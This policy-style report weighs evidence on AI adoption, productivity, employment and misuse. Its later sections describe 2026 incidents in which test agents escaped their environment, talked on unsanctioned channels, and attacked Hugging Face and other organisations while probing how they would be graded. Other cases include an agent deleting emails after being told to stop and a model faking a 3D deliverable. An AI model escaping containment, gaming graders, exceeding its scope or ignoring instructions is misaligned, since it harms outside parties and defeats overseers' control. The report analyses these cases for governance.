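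The saving on email seems to be real. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), an earlier analysis of the same trial, found that workers with Copilot replied to as many conversations as colleagues without it, and somewhat faster, so they weren't simply neglecting their inboxes. Time in meetings did not change, even though people used Copilot most often to summarise them. One possible reason is that meetings became more useful and people moved more of their work into them. Dillon and colleagues point out that a worker can change how she handles email by herself but needs her colleagues' agreement to shorten a meeting. The median participant had only one close colleague with Copilot.

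Use also varied between firms, with workers opening Copilot in 6.3% of weeks on average at the firm with the lowest use and 75% at the firm with the highest. The firm a person worked for explained about a quarter of the variation in use, more than twice as much as the person's earlier working habits did. All of these firms had the same software and had volunteered to try it early, so differences in capability can't explain the twelvefold difference in use, which is good evidence for the diffusion claim.

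The trial did not measure output, so it cannot show what the firms gained from the hours saved. It also could not show the benefits of reorganising around Copilot. Microsoft let each firm buy only 300 licences, enough for a small fraction of its staff, so the firms had little reason to reorganise.

### Whole freelance projects

The trials above measure how much AI helps a person, while Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, measured how often AI can do an entire paid job alone. Their study compares the AI's finished work with a professional's, so it is a test rather than a randomised trial. They collected 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most of them for clients on the freelance platform Upwork, such as an animated advertisement for a tree care company and a redesign of an engagement ring. The projects had taken the professionals 29 hours on average,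 and the median price was $200.

An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Human evaluators compare it with the freelancer's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate. When the test appeared in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, reached 2.5%. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the page where one of the test's two developers publishes the scores, reports that 46% of the failures were of poor quality and 36% were incomplete. (Some were both.)

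The best score has since risen quickly:

| Date | Best agent | Projects completed | Set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | Up to $30 per project |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | Anthropic's Cowork software |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | Up to 24 hours and $150 per project |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | Up to 24 hours and a fixed budget |

Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) reports the latest figures, from the 10 November leaderboard. Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra third with 20.8%, a difference of about one project. The record therefore depends heavily on a single model, and a month's difference in release dates can change the results.

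Better test conditions explain some of the rise. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) suspected that the first runs had underrated the models, which had only an hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. After the developers extended the time and installed more programs, Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4%. By July the agents had more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent criticised their work before they submitted it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes these changes and reports scores of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Fable 5. All three had the same kind of set-up, though Fable 5 had three times the budget because it costs more to run. Better models therefore seem to account for much of the increase.

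Using human evaluators makes the scores more credible. The Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge and adjusted it until it agreed with people about older models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as the human evaluators did. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that it should have modelled in 3D. An evaluator could catch this only by opening the 3D file, and AI agents are still weak at operating 3D software. Tests that rely on AI judges may overstate progress for the same reason.

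An AI agent can complete projects without making them cheaper. Suppose a client pays $150 for an attempt by an agent that succeeds 41.3% of the time, and hires a freelancer whenever it fails. For a $200 project, the expected cost is 150 + 0.587 × 200 = $267, so hiring the freelancer from the start would be cheaper. For a project at the average price of $633, the expected cost is $522, a saving of 18%. These figures assume that the agent uses all of Fable 5's budget from July, which it may not, and they leave out the time the client spends checking the work. Still, they illustrate why the share of tasks that AI can do may be much larger than the share that it pays to automate, which Acemoglu put at 23%.

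According to Welingelichte Kringen, the Center for AI Safety says the score doubles every three months and that AI may soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. The score has kept that pace so far, doubling about four times in just over a year, but at 41% it can double only once more. The test also covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. It leaves out jobs that involve talking to the client, physical work, and work whose results take time to appear. Completing 41% of the test's projects therefore doesn't show that AI can do 41% of remote work.

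Brand and Burnham make a similar point about GDPval, OpenAI's test of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. In February 2026, the best model matched or beat professionals on 74% of those tasks, while the best score on the Remote Labor Index was 4%. GDPval's tasks are shorter and mostly involve research and writing. In both tests, the AI gets everything it needs at the start, whereas an employee has to find out what the boss wants and which files are out of date. Brand and Burnham expect AI that scores well to change jobs more than replace them, with people doing less of the work themselves and spending more time planning, delegating and checking.

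Two other tests from 2026 suggest that this gap remains. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, the leading agents pass 42 to 46% of the tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on work that Epoch AI needed done. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two models that lead its own capabilities index. One employer's standard is a narrow basis for a general conclusion, but the tasks were not designed as a benchmark.

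### A trial about misuse

If people struggle to turn an AI model's abilities into useful work, those who want to cause harm may struggle too. Language models outperform experts on some biology benchmarks, which has raised fears that they could help beginners acquire dangerous laboratory skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that stood in for such skills. The study randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have only the internet. The models ran without their usual safety classifiers.

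The main outcome was finishing a core set of tasks. In the group with language models, 5.2% (4 people) succeeded, compared with 6.6% (5 people) in the internet group. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with the models cutting people's chances of success to about a quarter or more than doubling them.

The uncertainty is wide because the tasks were harder than Hong and colleagues had expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They therefore also combined the evidence from all the tasks, using a method they chose after the trial. In that analysis, AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI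 also tended to get further before they failed. The models probably helped a little, but less than their benchmark scores suggested.

Beginners may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, and the models often made mistakes on the most technical task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it grew more convinced it would have helped them.

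This is some evidence against the capability claim, because it shows that a worrying test score need not mean an equally large danger, but it should not reassure governments much. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as a worst case, since the models date from mid-2025 and people are getting better at using them. They tested novices, and a trained scientist might get more out of the same model. A real attempt would be harder because it would also require obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which the trial left out, but an attacker could take longer than the trial's eight weeks. Because a single success could be catastrophic, an average over 153 people is less informative about misuse than it would be about office work. The difficulty of manual work also doesn't protect anyone from a cyber attack, which an AI agent can carry out entirely on computers. Developers'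 own tests of dangerous capabilities cover newer models, but they are a separate kind of evidence.

### What trials can settle, and how quickly they age

A good trial can establish whether access to a particular tool made a difference for the people and tasks studied. This is valuable because people's own impressions are unreliable, as with the developers who wrongly believed they were faster. A trial is much less informative about what happens after an organisation has adapted to the tool. For example, a trial of electric motors in 1900 that left the factory's overhead shafts in place would have missed most of the gains of the 1920s.

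Adaptation doesn't always add to the gain measured in a trial. A programmer who writes code twice as fast may leave twice as much for a colleague to review, and a trial that times only the programmer wouldn't count the extra work. To measure the full effect, researchers would have to assign AI to whole firms at random, let them reorganise, and compare their output years later. Few firms would agree to go without AI for that long. METR has already had this problem with individual developers.

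By then the models would also be obsolete. Workers in the Copilot trial used the tools of 2023 and 2024, and the results came out in 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 while the laboratory trial was still running, and another six months passed before its results were published. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, with higher pay so that fewer people drop out. A government that relies on trials would need to repeat them often, and should treat a disappointing result from an old model as a lower limit on what newer ones might do.

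Newer models have narrowed the gap between test scores and work, most clearly for self-contained projects on a computer. The top score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3%, which better software and budgets cannot easily explain. AI slowed experienced programmers down in early 2025. It probably speeds them up now, but nobody has measured this well. The Copilot and laboratory trials each tested only the models available at the time, so they cannot show whether the gap has narrowed for office work in teams or for manual work by beginners.

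The gap has not closed, however. GPT-6 Astra scored nearly perfectly on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and, with OpenAI's preferred settings, on ARC-AGI-3, but it completed only about a fifth of the freelance projects, half as many as Fable 5.2. A labour ministry that used either of those scores to predict job losses would have greatly overestimated how much of this work Astra could do. The automation rate would be a better trigger for labour policy, as long as people keep judging the work and the projects remain secret.

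## Records of how firms and workers use AI

Trials measure how a tool affects the people who receive it. A government also needs to know how many firms have adopted AI and what has happened to their output, profits and staff, which it has to learn from surveys, payrolls and software logs. These records cover far more people than any trial, and some are only weeks old. But firms choose whether to use AI, so adopters may already have been growing faster than other firms before they adopted it.

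### How many firms use AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a copy of the results by the consultancy Kent Applied, puts the share that did at 17.3% in mid-November 2025, 21.8% in late July 2026 and 24.6% in early October. The share was 25.0% in the survey for the two weeks to 1 November.

The U.S. Census Bureau has changed its question about AI use twice within a year. Until November 2025 it asked about AI "in producing goods or services". *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) explains that this wording was meant to exclude simple tasks such as drafting emails. The Bureau now asks about AI use in "any of its business functions". *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) shows that the share of firms with at least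 250 employees that reported using AI rose from about 12% in September 2025 to about 30% by February 2026. Much of that rise must come from the new wording, but it is hard to say how much. The series also has a gap just before the change, because the Bureau collected no data during the government shutdown in autumn 2025.

In October 2026, to comply with an executive order, the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" in the question with "Super Intelligence" and explained in the same sentence that this was the new name for AI. A shop that uses a chatbot to write product descriptions is now counted as using "Super Intelligence". The reported share dipped from 24.6% to 24.2% and then rose to 25.0%, so the new name has made little visible difference so far.

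The question sets a low bar under either name, since it counts a hospital that uses AI to write appointment letters the same as one that uses AI to read scans. This may be why health care, despite heavy regulation, reports slightly more use than the average sector (27.6% in early October). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper based on extra questions in the same survey, finds that 57% of the firms that use AI use it in three or fewer business functions.

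The headline figure also counts every firm equally, regardless of size. In the winter of 2025–26, 18% of firms used AI, but those firms employed 32% of workers. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, 50 to 60% already used it. By October 2026, on Willison's averages, 41% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21 to 24% of firms with fewer than 50.

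Firms have predicted their own AI adoption well. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that in early 2025 about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and adoption had reached that level by the end of June. The following winter, firms' answers implied that 22% would be using AI within six months, and in July just under 22% were. Because adoption has followed firms' plans so closely, it looks more like ordinary investment than a shock.

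Other surveys give much higher figures because they sample different people. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of their firms actively used AI. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 American business owners in August 2026 and found that 86% used AI, up from 56% two years earlier, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). These owners had all attended the bank's training programme, so they are not typical. Only 18% of the AI users among them had fully integrated it into their core operations.

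Counts of individual users have a similar problem. OpenAI publishes the number of people who use ChatGPT each week, but someone who asks for one recipe counts the same as someone who works with it all day. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) measured both occasional and daily use in a late 2024 survey of 25,000 Danish workers. The workers were in 11 occupations where chatbots should be useful, such as accounting, teaching and software development. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40% of workers had used one for work, but only 7% did so every day. Where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied their own and trained people to use them, 93% had used one and 28% used one daily. These employers may attract workers who are already keen to use chatbots, so these measures may not have caused the whole difference. Still, this is the pattern one would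 expect if fit with practice and complementary innovation matter.

Company logs can show what people use AI for. The Anthropic Economic Index matches conversations with Anthropic's model Claude to a standard list of job tasks and classifies them by whether the user hands the task over or works on it with the model. The index covers only one company's customers, and it reports shares, which can mislead. If coding accounts for 400 of 1,000 conversations one year and 500 of 2,000 the next, its share falls from 40% to 25% even though people are using AI more for coding. The index is most useful for comparing occupations, and economists studying jobs have used it that way.

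### What firms get for their money

McKinsey, a consultancy, surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents from organisations with over $1 billion in revenue were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share stayed at 22% among smaller organisations. Agents remain uncommon in any single business function, with shares ranging from 3% in manufacturing to 12% in IT.

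FM magazine's *Companies’ financial value from AI holds firm in 2026* reports that 80% of respondents thought AI had improved individual productivity, but only 37% saw any effect on their organisation's earnings. ITPro describes the 37% as unchanged from the previous year, while IT Brief Australia gave 39% for the 2025 survey, so the share has not risen by either account. Yotzov and colleagues found that nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. A large majority of the executives used AI regularly, but executives' use averaged only an hour and a half a week.

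AI could be useful to firms even if the share reporting higher profits stays flat. If every law firm learned to draft contracts in half the time, competition would push down fees and clients would get the gain. But the firms' productivity would still rise, and most of the executives saw no change in productivity either.

The revenue of AI companies is another measure of how much people use AI. It reflects intensity of use, since a firm that uses AI all day pays more than one that tries it once a fortnight. It is also stronger evidence than what customers say about their use, because they are spending their own money. However, the figures that companies and their backers release are unaudited, and many are "annualised", which means multiplying a recent month by twelve. A company that took in $1 billion last month can report annualised revenue of $12 billion, even if half its customers are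 about to leave. If a coding tool resells another company's model, adding the two companies' revenues counts some money twice.

An AI supplier's revenue can also grow much faster than the benefit to its customers, and so overstate how much their work has changed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a medium-sized software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year. Output was measured in merged pull requests, which are packages of code changes that someone normally reviews before they become part of the product. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold.

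The spending may still have been worthwhile. If an engineer costs the company $15,000 a month, the AI adds about 6% to that cost, so a 10% gain in useful output would pay for it.

He and colleagues followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 to measure how much AI raised their output. Developers who were active in April 2026 produced 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. Some of this increase would have happened without AI, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting it with that of colleagues in the same months. Their preferred estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted AI, give gains of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from zero. The researchers think these methods underestimate an effect that grows with practice. Developers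 gained about 12% when they started using AI and more as they used it longer.

The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but only about 12% in older ones, where the estimate was statistically uncertain. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference. The contrast resembles that between factories built around electric motors and those that kept their old shafts. The company was unusually favourable to AI and didn't limit how much its developers could use, so He and colleagues regard the results as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

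Checking the code became the bottleneck. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the company responded mainly by having AI review the code that AI had written. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. People also commented on fewer pull requests. Narayanan expects checking to take up the time that AI saves on writing code, but this company also automated much of the checking. The share of changes that developers reversed did not rise, so quality did not collapse, but this is a rough measure that can miss unnoticed faults and code that will be hard to maintain.

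*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that AI tools increased developers' changes to code much more than their software releases. The study used records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to compare those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. Tools that complete a programmer's lines raised the number of saved changes ("commits") by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the cumulative increase to 140%, and adding agents that work by themselves brought it to 180%. The 180% increase in commits came with only 50% more projects and 30% more releases.

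Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human steps in between. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, close to Jones and Tonetti's 0.3, although the two numbers measure different things. They also found moderately more new apps on four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use. This may be partly because customers have limited time for apps, however good the new ones are.

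### Young workers and the dispute over AI's role

If AI is replacing people, the effect should eventually appear in employment records. Humlum and Vestergaard linked their survey to Danish tax records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll data from ADP, which processes wages for American firms. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, collected résumés and job advertisements to test whether remote work might explain what others had attributed to AI.

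| Study | What it compares | Records | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Workers and workplaces that adopted chatbots with those that did not | 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces, to December 2024 | No average effect on earnings or hours above 2% |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Occupations more and less exposed to AI | 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month, January 2021 to June 2026 | Young workers in exposed jobs 19% behind their peers |
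| Lambert and Schindler | Jobs more and less exposed to AI and to remote work | 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in four countries, 2017 to 2025 | Remote work predicts fewer junior hires, while most of AI's apparent effect disappears |

The Danish result is precise, and it holds even for workers who used chatbots daily or said they saved a lot of time. Most users (85%) reported spending the time they saved on other tasks, and some had taken on new ones, such as checking AI output. Adopters were also more likely to have changed occupation. Those who did saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than those of other workers, but they were too few to raise the average. The main limitation is that the records end in December 2024, before AI agents were common, so they show the effect of chatbots and cannot rule out a larger effect from later AI tools.

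Brynjolfsson and colleagues, using newer American data, find no widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, total employment in their sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89 workers rather than 110 for every 100 in 2022). About half of this shortfall comes from growth in the less exposed occupations rather than losses in the exposed ones.

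The gap has widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19%. Earlier versions of the study gave 13% and 16%, but they used a different calculation, so those figures aren't comparable. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The declines were concentrated in occupations where, according to the Anthropic Economic Index, people mainly delegate tasks to AI. Employment was flat or rose where people mainly work together with AI. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. One possible reason is that AI has learned what textbooks contain, which is most of what a new graduate can offer, but not what people learn on the job.

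Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Their summary of the update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), acknowledges that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the trends began before people widely used generative AI, and that the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Iscenko and Millet (2026) call the AI explanation flawed. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT existed.

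Remote work is a serious rival to AI as an explanation for the fall in junior hiring, because beginners need supervision, which is harder at a distance. Most jobs that people can do from home are also jobs that AI can help with. Lambert and Schindler put the correlation between the two rankings of occupations at 0.77, with software developers near the top of both and electricians near the bottom. When they tested exposure to AI and to remote work separately, a rise in either from one standard deviation below average to one above predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When they tested both together, the effect of remote work remained, but that of AI shrank sharply and often could not be distinguished from zero. Temple University (2026) reports that economist Joshua Mask also found lower pay for new workers in jobs suited to remote work but no consistent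 harm from exposure to AI.

Because the two rankings are so similar, the statistics depend heavily on the jobs where they differ, such as office work that AI could help with but that has to be done on site. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tested whether remote work explained their gap, partly with data that Lambert and Schindler gave them, and the gap persisted. The two teams may disagree because they measured different things. Lambert and Schindler looked at the balance between junior and senior hires up to 2025, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at how many young people were employed up to mid-2026. If AI became an important cause only recently, both could be right about their own period. Remote work doesn't obviously explain why the gap kept widening years after the pandemic, or why it is concentrated where people hand tasks over to AI.

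In Danish records, Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline in early-career employment in exposed occupations, but firms that had adopted chatbots did not account for it. This is another reason to doubt that AI is replacing beginners, because one would expect that to happen mainly at firms that use AI. AI could still be the cause, though, since a firm might stop hiring juniors in anticipation of AI before adopting it, or lose business to a competitor that uses it.

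If extended unemployment insurance depended on how many workers AI had displaced, officials would have to decide how much of the 19% to attribute to AI, and economists with millions of records cannot agree on that. It would be easier to base the support on a fall in the hiring of young people, whatever the cause. The right remedy would still depend on the cause. Better management of remote staff would help if Lambert and Schindler are right, but it would do little for beginners whose tasks AI has taken over.

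### Fast compared with electricity, slow compared with the models

AI has spread quickly by the standards of earlier technologies. About four years after ChatGPT's release, a quarter of American firms used AI, as did about 40% of those with 250 or more employees. Electric motors took some 36 years to supply half of factory power. The S-shaped curve that Griliches fitted to the spread of hybrid corn allows a rough projection for AI. If all firms eventually adopt AI, a curve through the Census figures for November 2025 and October 2026 has a speed (*b*) of about 0.5, and half of firms would be using AI around the end of 2028, six years after ChatGPT's release. This is only an illustration, based on less than a year of data. The comparison with motors also favors AI, because the Census Bureau's measure would count a factory with a single motor as a user, whereas the historical figure measures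 the share of factory power that motors supplied.

Adoption looks slow compared with improvement in the models. Between October 2025 and November 2026, the top score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold. Over roughly the same period, the share of firms using AI rose less than 1.5-fold, from 17.3% to 25.0%. These ratios exaggerate the contrast because a score that starts close to zero can easily multiply. The share of firms reporting any effect on earnings did not rise.

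Both sides can therefore find support in the same records. Narayanan and Kapoor would point to shallow use, flat earnings and the drop from 180% more commits to 30% more releases. Someone who expects rapid change would reply that averages hide the changes at the firms most willing to use AI. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the share of code changes written by AI rose from almost none to about 90%, and the company removed much of the bottleneck caused by human review within months of its announcement. Averages also take time to reflect such changes, as they did with electric motors.

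Future figures would count against the diffusion claim if the share of firms reporting higher earnings jumped within a year or two without much retraining or reorganisation, if developers gained as much when working on old code as on new code, or if software releases and use began to rise as fast as commits. An employment gap that widened and spread to experienced workers, mainly at firms that use AI, would be stronger evidence against the claim, because neither remote work nor a shortage of supervision could easily explain it.

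The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% over the next three years and to cut employment by 0.7%. If they are right, and AI can complete nearly every project on the Remote Labor Index by 2029, such small changes would be evidence against the view that general capability soon transforms the economy by itself. They would be much weaker evidence about AI-enabled crime or AI companies' use of AI in their own research.

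## Capability tests and incidents: harms that do not wait for adoption

Surveys of firms leave out anyone who can cause harm with AI without a firm's cooperation, such as a criminal who breaks into a hospital's records. In a May 2026 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that attackers can skip the slow process of organisational adoption. Their argument that AI will change jobs slowly therefore doesn't apply to misuse.

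The case for treating general capability as a policy problem starts from the fact that a disaster may depend on the most careless or malicious user, whereas productivity depends on what most firms do. Suppose 100,000 organisations run AI agents, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an agent doing serious damage. We should expect ten such accidents a year, even though 99.99% of the organisations have none. If the models improve, each accident may become worse even if no more firms adopt AI. AI R&D automation depends even less on adoption, because a laboratory can use a model for its own research before anyone outside knows it exists.

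AI systems are worse at freelance work than their test scores suggest. The danger could still be small if they fell equally short at causing harm, or if defenders kept up with attackers.

### Tests of cyber capability

In September 2026 OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework for dangerous capabilities. It had first treated a model as "High", the level below, seven months earlier. OpenAI announced the "Critical" rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and began releasing Astra two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use the full capabilities.

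The label is OpenAI's judgement of its own product, and the company gains if investors believe its models are powerful. But the label also has a disadvantage for OpenAI, which has to withhold some of Astra's capabilities from most of its customers.

TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, tested an early version of Astra in a simulation with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside the scope of its task. The earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs.

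These percentages depend on both a model's ability to carry out the attack and its tendency to exceed its instructions. A model that could carry out the attack but stuck to its task would score zero. Astra may therefore be more skilled than Sol, more inclined to exceed its instructions, or both. The result is weak evidence of what an ordinary customer could do, because customers get Astra with the filters on. It is more relevant to laboratories, which often switch the filters off for testing.

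### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed an intrusion into its systems. It said the intrusion was "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system" (quoted in Hendrix, 2026, *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*), but it did not yet know whose system it was. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill, and had reduced their usual refusals for the test. The agents got out of the test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July, about a week before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

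METR sent three people to investigate. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), they spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts. Ingram reports that they found roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through a message board OpenAI had not sanctioned, and about 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

METR's investigators concluded that the agents were mostly trying to find out how OpenAI would grade their work, and in particular to learn about a check that OpenAI never ran. Early accounts had assumed that the agents were looking for the test's answers. Marcus, in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, took some comfort from that, because the system was "just trying to cheat on a test" and had not set itself a goal. His point still holds, since the agents were pursuing a goal that came from the test. But this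 means that a system with no hostile aim of its own can attack a company that has nothing to do with its task.

The damage was limited. The agents reached four accounts, and researchers quoted in *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) thought the attack was noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable. MINT Research reports that OpenAI's software for monitoring the agents' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but OpenAI was not running it during these tests.

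Many commentators therefore blamed OpenAI rather than its models. In *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, Olson (2026) argues that describing the agents as a "civilization" or a conspiracy distracts from human failures and inadequate safeguards. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026) worries that self-serving hype will steer regulators towards the wrong fixes. The computer scientist John Thickstun goes furthest, saying in Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’* that OpenAI tells the public its technology is dangerous so that investors will conclude it is powerful.

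OpenAI's publicity can't explain everything, because Hugging Face had described an autonomous attacker before it knew that OpenAI was involved, and it had no reason to flatter a company that had just broken into its systems. Negligence also explains only part of the harm. A much weaker model would have harmed nobody in the same unmonitored environment, though a security team watching the agents would probably have stopped them.

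Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, writes that expert assessments and cyber benchmarks had led Epoch AI to expect that leading models could carry out an attack like this. Test scores so seem to predict hacking better than they predict office work. An agent attacking a computer system usually learns at once whether a step has worked, needs no licence, and doesn't have to satisfy a client's taste.

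### Other agents that reached real systems

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' data (Fowler, 2026, *Fragments*). Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests dated back to April, so a breach may have gone unnoticed for about three months.

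The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* explains how one of these cases came about. Claude was taking part in a hacking exercise and had been wrongly told that it had no internet access. It therefore treated the real systems it came across as part of the exercise, and continued even though it had flagged a problem while reasoning. A person given the same false information might have made the same mistake, but would probably have stopped to ask.

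More cases became public over the following weeks:

| Case | What happened | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | About 700 OpenAI agents attacked, and reached four accounts | Hugging Face detected the intrusion |
| Anthropic's tests | Claude models got into three organisations | Anthropic checked its records after OpenAI's announcement |
| AISI's cyber tests | OpenAI and Anthropic agents behaved in ways their testers had not sanctioned | AISI published a report on 4 August |
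| RubyGems | OpenAI agents attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious software | The press reported it in September |
| Old wiki site | OpenAI agents used it to communicate despite restrictions | Details emerged around the start of September |

OpenAI knew about the wiki case before then and had decided not to disclose it, according to the newsletter *AI 185 preference cascade*. Agents in ordinary use have also caused smaller-scale trouble. *Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, 2026) describes one that published an attack on an engineer who had rejected its code, and another that kept deleting a Meta safety director's emails while she told it to stop.

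These cases are good evidence that agents can cause harm before anyone adopts them, since one of the models that attacked Hugging Face had not been released. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens, because laboratories run many tests and nobody has published how many ended without incident. The count of incidents is probably also too low, because Anthropic found its cases only when another company's accident prompted it to look.

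All the cases in the table happened in tests, often with safeguards reduced, and none involved a criminal. A criminal using a commercial model would have to get past those safeguards first. But Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a company's filters, are at most a few months behind the best closed ones. If they are right, criminals will soon be able to use capabilities that only laboratories had in July 2026.

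### Capability, power and the failure to withhold it

Narayanan and Kapoor have answered fears about dangerous agents mainly by arguing that people can withhold power from AI, however capable it is. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that the definition of "powerful AI" given by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, mixes capability with power. The definition includes things a system can do, such as proving unsolved theorems, and things people have to let it do, such as ordering materials and directing experiments.

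The incidents expose a gap in this argument. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without OpenAI ever deciding to let them. The company had failed to withhold the power to do so, and the agents' capabilities helped them get past the existing restrictions. A stronger system may get past barriers that would contain a weaker one, so capability and power are not fully independent.

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that the benefits and risks of AI arise when it is deployed, not when it is developed. They revised this view in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), admitting that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing. They also say they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. And they underrated the jaggedness of AI capabilities, so they underestimated how quickly AI could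 improve in areas such as cybersecurity.

They still regard the incidents as mainly a security failure. They think known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and that more spending on control will do more good than more spending on alignment (training AI to have the right aims). To ensure that known controls are used, they want companies to be liable for what their agents do and laboratories to meet operating standards. Their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute said that keeping control of AI did not require technical breakthroughs, but they now say that people will be able to control more capable agents only with enough investment in new methods.

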